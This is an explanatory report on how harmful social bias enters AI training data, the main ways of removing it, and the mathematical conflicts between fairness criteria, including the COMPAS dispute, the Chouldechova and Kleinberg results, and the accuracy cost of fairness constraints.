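# Removing harmful bias from AI training data, and what it costs other values

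## How bias enters training data, and the ways of removing it

A language model is a computer program that writes by calculating how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, adjusting it until its predictions come close to what people actually wrote. Image generators learn in a similar way from captioned pictures. Both kinds of model learn the patterns in their training data, including patterns about social groups, such as which jobs tend to go with which sex. Researchers call a systematic pattern in the data or in a model's output harmful bias when it demeans or disadvantages a social group. People disagree about which patterns fit that definition, and therefore about which ones developers should remove.

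Pronouns are a simple case. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten freely downloadable models from 2024 and 2025 on sentences such as "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair", which give no clue to the person's gender, and compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Nine of the ten models ranked "she" highest for "nurse", and eight ranked "he" highest for "engineer". But the smallest model put "he" first for all sixty occupations in the test, including nurse and receptionist, while a larger model from the same family put "she" first for all but five, including carpenter and plumber among the exceptions.

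The same thing happens in ordinary writing tasks, mostly when the text doesn't specify a person's gender. In April 2025, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues had two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rewrite 640 short texts in a journalistic or humorous style (*ProText*, 2026). Where the original gave no gender, the models sometimes supplied one, adding "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Where the original already used "he" or "she", the rewrites got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time.

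### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a modern language model in two phases. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most data, often trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. The second phase, post-training, shapes the model's behaviour with smaller and more deliberately chosen datasets.

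*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) describes the three post-training steps of OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers trained it first on about 2.1 million instructions paired with responses, then on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check. The institute publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each step. Few developers do this, so researchers often use OLMo models to study where bias comes from.

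### Five routes into the model

People who write online are an unrepresentative sample of humanity. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, put English at roughly 50 to 60% of web content, and at 92.65% and 89.7% of the training text of the earlier models GPT-3 and Llama 2. Within English, American usage dominates. They counted 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms in six pretraining collections, where American spellings had a share of between 73% and 87%. A preference for American spelling is harmless in itself, but the same mechanism gives any group with little presence online little presence in the model. The imbalance extends to the people who are written about. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to a count cited by Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) in *How Far Can Bias Go?*

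Developers then choose which text to collect. Many start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the archive omits pages that require a login, including much of social media, and that developers generally use a filtered version. Copyright also affects the selection. The developers of GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, wanted only permissively licensed text for their public collection. According to *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026), this ruled out Wikipedia, whose licence requires adaptations to be shared on the same terms, and favoured archive material at least a century old. The developers also avoided Reddit and most of Common Crawl, partly to keep out "discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions". These two policies conflict, because the old archives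 are lawful to use but reflect the outlook of their time.

Bias also enters through labels. A toxicity classifier, which scores how hateful, obscene or abusive a text is, learns from examples that people have labelled, including the ones they misjudged. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) reports that such classifiers wrongly mark tweets in African-American English as negative more often than tweets in Standard American English. Post-training also depends on labels, because a person or a model has to decide which of two answers is better. These choices can also counter a stereotype. Thaler and colleagues studied UltraFeedback, a dataset of such choices, and found more male than female words in both the accepted and the rejected answers, but the imbalance was smaller in the accepted answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%).

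Many prediction systems learn from records of past outcomes, so bias can enter through what those records measure. The best-known case is a program widely used in American health care to pick out patients for extra help, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated them as a measure of medical need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to care was unequal, white patients ran up higher costs than equally sick Black patients, so the program ranked the Black patients as less needy. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that a better measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The corrected version was both fairer and more accurate, though *AI health literacy as a foundation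 for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. A filter for offensive content would not have caught this bias, because such data contain no prejudiced sentences.

Finally, training can strengthen a pattern that the data already contain. Thaler and colleagues counted how often 220 occupations appear alongside male and female words in Dolma, the dataset used to train the first OLMo model, and found that only 28 leaned female. On average, occupations lay 0.25 from an even split in the data, equivalent to 75–25, and 0.35 in the base model's own writing, equivalent to 85–15. The way the program picks words cannot fully explain this increase, because it also appeared when the program drew words at random in proportion to their calculated probabilities. Always picking the likelier word would exaggerate an imbalance, since a program that gave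 "he" a 70% probability would then write "he" every time.

Image generators show large gaps too. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, produced 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion. Women make up 48% of American scientists in the labour statistics they used, but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the version. They compared the pictures with the workforce, not with the training pictures, where some of the gap may already exist. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found one generator that enlarged the gender gaps of the US workforce by about 44%, but also two that reduced them.

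Post-training can also change how often a model writes about women. Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first post-training step, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Carpenters and mechanics nevertheless remained the least likely to be women. The instruction data do not explain the shift, because female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Evening out word counts in a dataset therefore does not guarantee that the model's output will even out too.

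### What people mean by bias

People who argue about bias in AI often use the word in different senses. In statistics, bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. A stereotype is a generalisation about a group that someone applies to its members regardless of the individual. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 95.2% of the men and 22.2% of the women engineers when only a name hinted at a person's gender.

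A model can easily be biased in one of these senses but not the other. About 87% of registered nurses in the United States are women, according to the figures Gupta and Brown use. A model that writes "she" for 87% of nurses has no statistical bias relative to that workforce, but it still associates the job with women, which anyone who thinks job titles should be gender-neutral will object to. Gallegos and colleagues state both standards formally. "Equal neutral associations" requires words for different groups to be equally probable in a neutral context, so that P(he | nurse) = P(she | nurse). "Replicated distributions" requires the model's associations to match those in some reference dataset. If the reference is the American workforce, a model cannot satisfy both for nurses. Someone also has to choose the reference, since the share of women in a job differs between countries and decades.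 Gadhia and colleagues use American labour statistics as a point of comparison but explicitly do not treat them as a target.

Another kind of bias is unequal error rates, where a system makes mistakes about one group more often than about another. For example, a toxicity classifier may wrongly flag one dialect more often than others. This can happen without any stereotype, if the training data has too few examples from the group. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* defines algorithmic bias in roughly this sense, as differences in a model's results or performance that may lead to different outcomes for different groups.

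Political slant is a consistent lean towards one side on contested public questions. A model can have equal error rates for every group and still favour one party's position on taxation. Confusing the senses of "bias" does most damage where political slant overlaps with stereotyping, because people can disagree about whether a change removes a stereotype or inserts a political view. Proof that the model matches the labour figures will not settle that disagreement.

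Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, or from its absence. Examples include slurs, stereotypes and phrases like "both genders", which leaves out people who are neither male nor female. Allocational harm occurs when a system withholds jobs, loans, care or other goods from a group. The nurse's pronoun is a representational harm and the health-care program an allocational one, but one kind can lead to the other. For example, women can miss out on jobs when a model that associates engineering with men ranks applicants. Gallegos and colleagues also require that social bias arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries". They acknowledge that "social bias" is a subjective and normative term, and someone who rejects their condition will count different cases as bias.

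### Where developers can intervene

Developers can filter or rebalance the data before training starts. Filtering removes text, and can use a blocklist, which discards any document containing a listed word, or a classifier that scores each document. Rebalancing changes the proportions of the data, either by giving some examples more weight or by adding new ones. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, compare three ways of altering text, which differ considerably in what they destroy: deleting stereotypical sentences about a group, deleting every sentence that mentions the group, and swapping references to one group for references to another.

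Swapping is the basis of counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training sentences with the group terms exchanged:

- Before: "The nurse said she would be late."
- After: "The nurse said she would be late." and "The nurse said he would be late."

Adding a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped makes both pronouns appear equally often after "nurse" in the training data. In one variant, the developer keeps only the swapped sentence. In another, a coin toss decides whether to swap, so the dataset does not grow. All three methods need a list of word pairs, and such lists are incomplete and sometimes produce ungrammatical sentences.

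A developer can also leave the data alone and change the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. This is usually the model's prediction error. The developer adds a penalty for bias, so the objective becomes prediction error + λ × bias penalty. The penalty might be the difference between the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" after a list of job titles. The developer chooses λ, which sets the penalty's weight relative to prediction error.

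Developers can also reduce bias in post-training. They write or select examples of the desired behaviour, or collect judgements about which of two answers is better, and train the finished base model on them. Gallegos and colleagues describe one version in which a writer drafts prompts and example answers on sensitive topics, tests the trained model, and revises the examples where it still falls short.

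Developers can also alter the model's internal representations. A model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and certain directions correspond to attributes such as gender. Concept erasure changes the vectors so that the attribute can no longer be read from them. In the simplest version, the developer finds a direction *g*, of length one, that separates male from female words and replaces each vector *v* with *v* − (*v* · *g*)*g*. This subtracts the part of *v* that points along *g* and leaves the rest unchanged.

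Last comes screening while the system is in use. A guardrail is a separate model that checks prompts and answers and blocks the ones it scores as harmful. Other tools rewrite the answer:

- Before: "The doctor finished his rounds."
- After: "The doctor finished their rounds."

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) warns that correcting answers in this way often slows the system noticeably and can introduce new errors. The method's main practical advantage is that it requires no access to the model's internals, so a company can apply it to a model it rents. By contrast, only the original developer can use a pretraining filter, and changing the filter later means repeating the most expensive part of training.

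### Values that removal may conflict with

Engineers usually mention the loss of accuracy first. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) says that techniques for reducing bias often reduce performance too. General capability is a broader concern, since it includes everything a model knows and can do outside the task at hand. Van Oort and colleagues concede that the web sources they avoided are rich in information about the world.

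Removal can also harm the groups it is meant to protect. Gallegos and colleagues note that blocklists miss harmful documents and can disproportionately discard text by minority writers, which leaves those groups less represented in the data. Removal can conflict with truthfulness when a pattern is real. A model that portrayed half the nurses of 1950 as men would misreport history, and some differences between groups matter in medicine or law today. Removal can also conflict with free expression, because text that offends one reader may be another person's satire, testimony or lawful opinion.

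A less obvious conflict is between measuring bias and protecting privacy. To find out whether a system treats groups differently, a developer has to know who belongs to which group, and race, religion and sexual orientation are among the things people have most reason to keep private.

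## Proofs that fairness criteria conflict

A developer who knows which group each person belongs to still has to decide what should be equal between the groups. Researchers have proposed many criteria, mostly for systems that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a defendant will be arrested again. Several of these criteria are mathematically incompatible as long as the outcome really is more common in one group than in another.

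A system of this kind sorts the members of each group into four cells, which together form a confusion table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Does not have the outcome | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group that has the outcome. The true positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags. The false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. The positive predictive value, PPV = TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

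### Four criteria

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a person has the outcome, and Ŷ = 1 means the system flags them. S is the person's risk score, G is their group (*a* or *b*), and the vertical bar means "among people for whom".

- Demographic parity: the system flags the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).
- Equalized odds: both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and y = 0.
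- Predictive parity: among flagged people, the same share of each group has the outcome. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b).
- Calibration: a given score corresponds to the same frequency of the outcome in both groups. P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every score s.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven fairness criteria and explains what motivates them. Equalized odds reflects the idea that people who behave the same way should get the same treatment whatever their group. Predictive parity and calibration reflect the idea that a label or a score should be equally good evidence about everyone who receives it. Demographic parity suits cases where being selected is a benefit, such as a job offer, and where the makeup of those chosen should match that of the applicants. Its weakness is that even a system that predicts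 everyone's behaviour perfectly will violate it when base rates differ between groups.

Scores can be calibrated without satisfying predictive parity. Suppose a score of 6 means a 60% chance of the outcome in both groups, a score of 9 means 90%, and the system flags everyone who scores 6 or more. The scores are calibrated, but if most flagged people in one group score 9 and most in the other score 6, flagged people in the first group are more likely to have the outcome.

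### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known clash between these criteria concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its maker, Northpointe, based the score on a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests and employment but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts, treating a score of 5 or more out of 10 as high risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants high risk. The percentages below come from the same counts.

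| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high rating. Northpointe replied that the program satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high rating was about equally reliable for both races. Other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) confirmed from the data both the unequal error rates and the roughly equal reliability.

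The two sides were answering different questions. Judges want to know how likely someone rated high risk is to be arrested again, and that hardly depended on race. But for defendants who would not reoffend, the question is how likely the program is to rate them high risk anyway, which depended heavily on race. ProPublica made roughly this point in its response to the company, saying that the program's customers were mainly judges and that things looked very different from the defendants' side.

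Chouldechova found considerable gaps in the error rates even at a higher cutoff than ProPublica's, which some critics thought too low. Differences in criminal history do not explain the whole gap either. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants' odds of a high rating were 2.6 times those of white defendants, and still 1.72 times after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

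Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica correctly dropped people without a new arrest whom it could not follow for a full two years, but mistakenly kept 998 people from the same period who had been rearrested. This raised the overall rearrest rate to 45.1%, compared with 36.2% in the corrected data, and inflated the predictive values. It did not change the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people without a new arrest, so the correction does not undermine ProPublica's main complaint.

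### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova explained the pattern with an identity that follows from the four cells of the confusion table. Take a group of N people. The number with the outcome is *p*N, so TP = TPR × *p*N. The number without it is (1 − *p*)N, so FP = FPR × (1 − *p*)N. Dividing one by the other gives

FP / TP = [FPR × (1 − *p*)] / [TPR × *p*].

The definition of PPV gives the same ratio in another form. If 80% of flagged people have the outcome, there are 20 false positives for every 80 true ones, and in general FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives

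FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only one of the three factors on the right differs between them. The group with the higher base rate must therefore have the higher false positive rate. The only exceptions, both trivial, are a system that never flags anyone wrongly and one that never flags anyone correctly.

The table illustrates this with two groups of 1,000 people, Group A with a base rate of 50% and Group B with a base rate of 20%. In both groups, the system finds 80% of the people with the outcome, and 80% of its flags are correct. The last column shows the results for Group B if the developer raises that group's false positive rate to match Group A's.

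| | Group A | Group B | Group B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The adjusted system satisfies equalized odds, but the adjustment doesn't help anyone in Group A. The system now wrongly flags 120 more people in Group B, where half of its flags are mistakes.

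The developer could instead require a PPV of 80% in both groups and bring Group A's false positive rate down to 5%. Group A's TPR would then have to fall to 20% by the identity, so the system would find only 100 of the 500 people it should find. Chouldechova did the same calculation for COMPAS and found that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate and predictive value as white defendants would mean missing about 70% of those who are later arrested again, up from 28%.

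She thought that giving up predictive parity might be better in some cases, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. This also has a drawback, because the same rating could then imply a different chance of rearrest for each group. On ProPublica's counts, if COMPAS had had the same error rates for Black defendants as for white ones, 70% of Black defendants rated high would have been arrested again, compared with 59% of white ones. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take the same rating more seriously when the defendant was Black.

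Under the identity, however, only part of the gap in the COMPAS figures was unavoidable. With equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the program correctly flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again than of the white defendants who were.

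Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. The system flags a share of each group equal to *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, it flags 50% of Group A and 32% of Group B. These shares can be equal only if TPR equals FPR, in which case people with the outcome are no more likely to be flagged than people without it.

Demographic parity and predictive parity can hold together, at least for yes-or-no decisions. If the system flags 200 people in each group and is right about 160 in each, it meets both criteria. But it finds 80% of the people with the outcome in Group B and only 32% of those in Group A. Among the people it does not flag, 42.5% in Group A and 5% in Group B have the outcome, so a "low risk" label means something very different in the two groups.

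### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns a single cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the outcome. This is a strict form of calibration.
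- People with the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- People without the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

The two conditions on averages are the equivalent of equalized odds for scores without a cutoff. By the theorem, a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

The core of the proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, a group's scores must add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. By assumption, both averages are the same in the two groups. Group A from the example has 500 people without the outcome and 500 with it, so 500*x* + 500*y* = 500, or *x* + *y* = 1. Group B has 800 without the outcome and 200 with it, so 800*x* + 200*y* = 200, or 4*x*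 + *y* = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3*x* = 0, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Everyone without the outcome therefore scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which means the predictions are perfect.

When base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have many solutions, so the three conditions are compatible. For example, giving everybody the base rate as their score meets all three, but it is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people. A particular system can still violate the conditions even when base rates are equal.

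The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges' estimates as well as those of software. Based on this research, ProPublica later reported that the bias it had found "arises inevitably from the test's design". That is misleading, because Northpointe could have designed a test with equal error rates, although nobody could have designed one that also kept its ratings equally reliable for both races.

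The problem is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold. The paper also gives a short proof that, when base rates differ between two groups, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of these full-score criteria: the same distribution of scores in both groups (demographic parity), the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome (equalized odds), and the same meaning for each score in both groups (calibration).

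Their main theorem goes further, showing that any finite list of fairness criteria leaves some further criterion violated as long as the two groups' data differ at all, even when the base rates are equal. Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in one group with its average in the other. Two groups can agree on every average in a finite list and still differ in some other respect. For example, they may have the same average score while the scores in one are far more spread out. Someone can add a check on the spread, but the groups may then differ in something else. The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it guarantees only that a violated criterion exists, not that anybody would have a reason to care about it. The paper also proves that the largest possible remaining difference shrinks as a developer adds well-chosen checks.

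### How much room approximation leaves

All these results concern exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a method can nearly meet their three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or the predictions are nearly perfect. But Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners usually accept differences of a few percentage points, and that this tolerance makes the criteria much easier to satisfy together.

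They first allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy each to differ by up to five points between two groups with base rates of 30% and 50%. By their formula, three quarters of all possible combinations of error rates in the first group have a match in the second that stays within these limits. They found no simple formula when they replaced accuracy with predictive value, so they used a computer to count the solutions on a grid. It found 3,640 solutions with no tolerance, all for equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. At five points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and more when the base rates were close to 50% than when both were low.

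The COMPAS base rates are 12 points apart, which is within this range, but the base rates in the worked example are 30 points apart, which is outside it. Even if the developer lets TPR and PPV each differ between the groups by five points around 80%, in whichever direction most narrows the gap in false positive rates, those rates only move from 20% and 5% to about 16% and 6%.

Bell and colleagues then tested five real datasets. For each, they checked whether any selection of people could keep error rates and predictive values close between groups when 30% of those selected were mistakes. For predicting employment in New York, where base rates ranged from 42% to 50% across racial groups, such a selection existed whatever share of people the system could select. There was none for a German test taken by Ukrainian school leavers, where base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns. There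 was also none for the Ukrainian-language test, where the base rates for girls and boys were only 6.4 points apart but both were low (4.3% and 10.7%).

In these experiments, the computer already knew people's outcomes when it selected them, so the results show that a fair selection was possible in principle, but not that a system could find one from the information available beforehand. Still, they count against the claim in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) that such criteria cannot be met together in the real world "even to an approximation". The criteria can sometimes be met together when base rates are close and a few points of difference are acceptable.

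### Whether fairness requires all of the criteria

The theorems rule out fairness only if fairness requires all of the conflicting criteria. Hedden argues that none of the eleven criteria he lists, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness, because a plainly fair algorithm can violate all the others at once, even when base rates are equal.

A simplified version of his example uses coin flips. Everyone in two rooms holds a coin marked with its exact chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the mark and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. In the first room, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In the second room, the chances are 60% and 40%. Both rooms have a base rate of 50%, and nobody could make better predictions than the algorithm. Yet its expected false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, and its predictive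 values are 90% and 60%. These rates differ because the coins in the second room are harder to predict. The algorithm ignores which room a person is in and treats identical coins identically, so it is hard to see whom it wrongs.

Hedden's conclusion applies only to predictions, and people can still use a fair prediction unfairly. He also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence that something is wrong, even if they are not wrong in themselves. On his view, ProPublica's finding was a good reason to investigate COMPAS but did not prove it unfair.

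One reply is that defendants are unlike coins. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a paper that Hertweck wrote with three other researchers in response to Hedden. The paper argues that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The mark on a coin gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, while a defendant's score reflects what happened to other people who gave similar answers on a questionnaire. If the questionnaire is less informative about one group, its innocent members are harmed by a choice that the developer could have made differently. Hedden's example rules this out by assuming that the algorithm has all the relevant information.

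In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024), the economist Kasy objects to this framing of the question. He argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness encode the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that the apparent contradictions between the definitions vanish once profits are maximised. He would rather have researchers study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. This doesn't change the arithmetic, since a profitable lender with unequal base rates still has unequal error rates or unequal predictive values. But it draws attention to how much a wrong decision hurts the person concerned, which the criteria leave out.

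### Why cleaner data does not remove the conflict

Removing prejudice from the data may or may not end the conflict between fairness criteria, depending on why the base rates differ.

Sometimes the difference in base rates is a measurement error. COMPAS aims to predict new offences, but the data only record new arrests. Chouldechova points out that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the statistics she used, so many people who appear law-abiding in the data may have reoffended. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the recorded base rates will differ more than the true ones, or in the opposite direction. Suppose the true base rate were 50% in both Groups A and B, but the records included only two in five cases in Group B. Group B's recorded base rate would then be 20%. Correcting the records would make the base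 rates equal and remove the conflict. Better labels would also help in the case of the American health-care program that used cost as a measure of need.

But if the true rates are 50% and 20%, perfectly accurate records will show those rates, and the identity still applies. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem takes the outcomes as given, so it applies whatever caused the difference, even an injustice such as unequal schooling or poverty.

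Rebalancing the training data does not remove this conflict. A developer can add or drop examples until the outcome is equally common in both groups, but the criteria apply to the people the system will later judge, whose base rates have not changed. Removing information about group membership from the model's internal representations, as in concept erasure, has a related limit. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, features that contain no information about a person's group, either overall or among people with the same outcome, also contain no information about the outcome. Features that hide group membership only partly can still help predict the outcome, but the larger the difference in base rates, the more fairness a developer has to give up for the same predictive power.

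### What the theorems mean for open-ended text

The theorems apply directly to a language model used as a classifier, for example to sort job applications into two piles. They also apply to the tools that clean training data, because a pretraining filter is a classifier too. Suppose 10% of the posts on one forum and 2% of those on another are abusive. On each forum, a filter catches 80% of the abusive posts, and 80% of the posts it removes are abusive. By the identity, it will delete 2.2% of the harmless posts on the first forum but only 0.4% on the second. If the forums belong to different communities, the filter deletes harmless posts from one community at about five times the rate of the other, although it catches the same share of abuse in both and its removals are correct equally often.

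In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six leading language models to invent an American chief executive, 30 times each. Women made up 77% to 100% of the invented executives, depending on the model. To judge whether that is fair, someone has to decide what the share should be. It could be 33.0%, women's share of chief executive jobs in the United States; 49.8%, their share of the country's residents; or 50%, an even split.

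Zheng and colleagues explain why none of the four criteria can settle the matter. Demographic parity compares decisions about people whose group is known beforehand, but the prompt contains no such person, and the character's gender appears only in the answer. Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all need a true outcome, and there is no fact about an invented CEO that the model could get wrong. Impossibility theorems about these criteria therefore don't apply either. Zheng and colleagues instead identify what they call the missing-target problem, which is that measuring who appears in the stories does not determine who ought to appear.

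They propose using the population of the country named in the prompt as the target, unless the purpose is something like simulating a workforce. They defend this as a premise that others may reject, and say that calling a departure from the target unfair requires a further argument. They measured how much the choice of target matters using 51,840 generated characters in six roles and 12 geographic settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' output was 0.51 to 0.61 away from the population target. Replacing that target with an equal share for every category changed the distance for a given role and place by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, for the same texts.

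Other researchers try to adapt the old criteria to text. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) notes that group criteria compare numbers, which makes them a poor fit for long answers. Its general criterion is |B(answers for group a) − B(answers for group b)| ≤ ε, where B is some statistic of the answers and ε is the tolerated difference. Which differences the criterion detects depends on B. Two sets of career advice may be equally long and polite but recommend different jobs, so the paper compares the answers by meaning.

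Developers can also apply fairness criteria less directly, during post-training. They often train a reward model to score answers by how good people are likely to find them, then train the language model to earn high scores. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) applies a form of demographic parity to these scores, requiring the average to be about the same for every social group. This gives researchers a number to compare, but it has the same weakness as other uses of demographic parity. If the answers for one group really are worse, equal average scores would be a sign that the reward model is wrong.

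Anthis and colleagues make the broadest argument about language models. A tool for predicting rearrest serves one jurisdiction, where researchers can at least measure the base rates. A general-purpose model has no definite population, and its uses have conflicting requirements. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex. Developers cannot simply delete such information from the training text, either. If a sentence explains that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, removing the country also removes the clue that she went to Brazil. When one model passes its output to another, as a chatbot does with an image generator, the two may be fair separately but unfair in combination. Anthis and colleagues concede that they did not develop these arguments mathematically and that a new framework designed for general-purpose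 models might avoid the difficulties. The "impossibility" in their title is therefore a weaker claim than the one Kleinberg and colleagues proved for risk scores.

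## Theory and field tests on what fairness costs in accuracy

In theory, most fairness criteria conflict with accuracy as well as with each other. Adding a fairness requirement to a system that already makes the best possible predictions cannot make it more accurate, and will usually make it less accurate. The size of the loss varies a great deal in practice. If the records researchers use to measure accuracy are biased, the apparent loss may even be an improvement.

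### The threshold argument

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues worked out the theory for judges who decide which defendants to detain before trial. Let *r* be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, given everything the judge knows. Let *c* be the cost of detaining one person, as a fraction of the benefit of preventing one violent crime. Detaining someone has an expected net benefit of *r* − *c*. The total benefit is greatest when the judge detains everyone whose *r* is above *c* and nobody else, because any other rule either detains someone for whom *r* − *c* is negative or releases someone for whom it is positive.

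The same reasoning applies to accuracy. If someone has a probability *r* of offending, a prediction that they will offend has a probability *r* of being right, and a prediction that they won't has a probability 1 − *r*. The most accurate rule therefore predicts an offence whenever *r* is above 50%, whatever the person's group. A fairness requirement limits which rules can be used, so it cannot improve on this accuracy and may reduce it. There is no loss if the most accurate rule already meets the requirement, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this unlikely. Even when two groups have the same average risk, one may have more people at the extremes, so a single threshold will flag more of its members.

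They proved that the best rule under demographic parity, or under equal false positive rates, sets a separate risk threshold for each group. Suppose the thresholds are 20% for one group and 10% for the other. The judge then releases people in the first group with a 19% risk and detains people in the second with an 11% risk. Detaining one of the former instead of one of the latter would prevent more crime without increasing the number of people detained, but it would break the fairness requirement.

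To estimate the loss, they used ProPublica's data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County and trained their own risk model, which was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. Each rule in the table detains 30% of defendants and is compared with a single threshold based only on public safety.

| Requirement | Extra violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom the single threshold would release |
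|---|---|---|
| Same detention rate for both races | 9% | 17% |
| Same false positive rate for both races | 7% | 14% |
| Same detention rate among people with a similar number of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold also has a drawback. It would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested for a violent crime in the following two years, it would detain 32% of those who are Black and 14% of those who are white.

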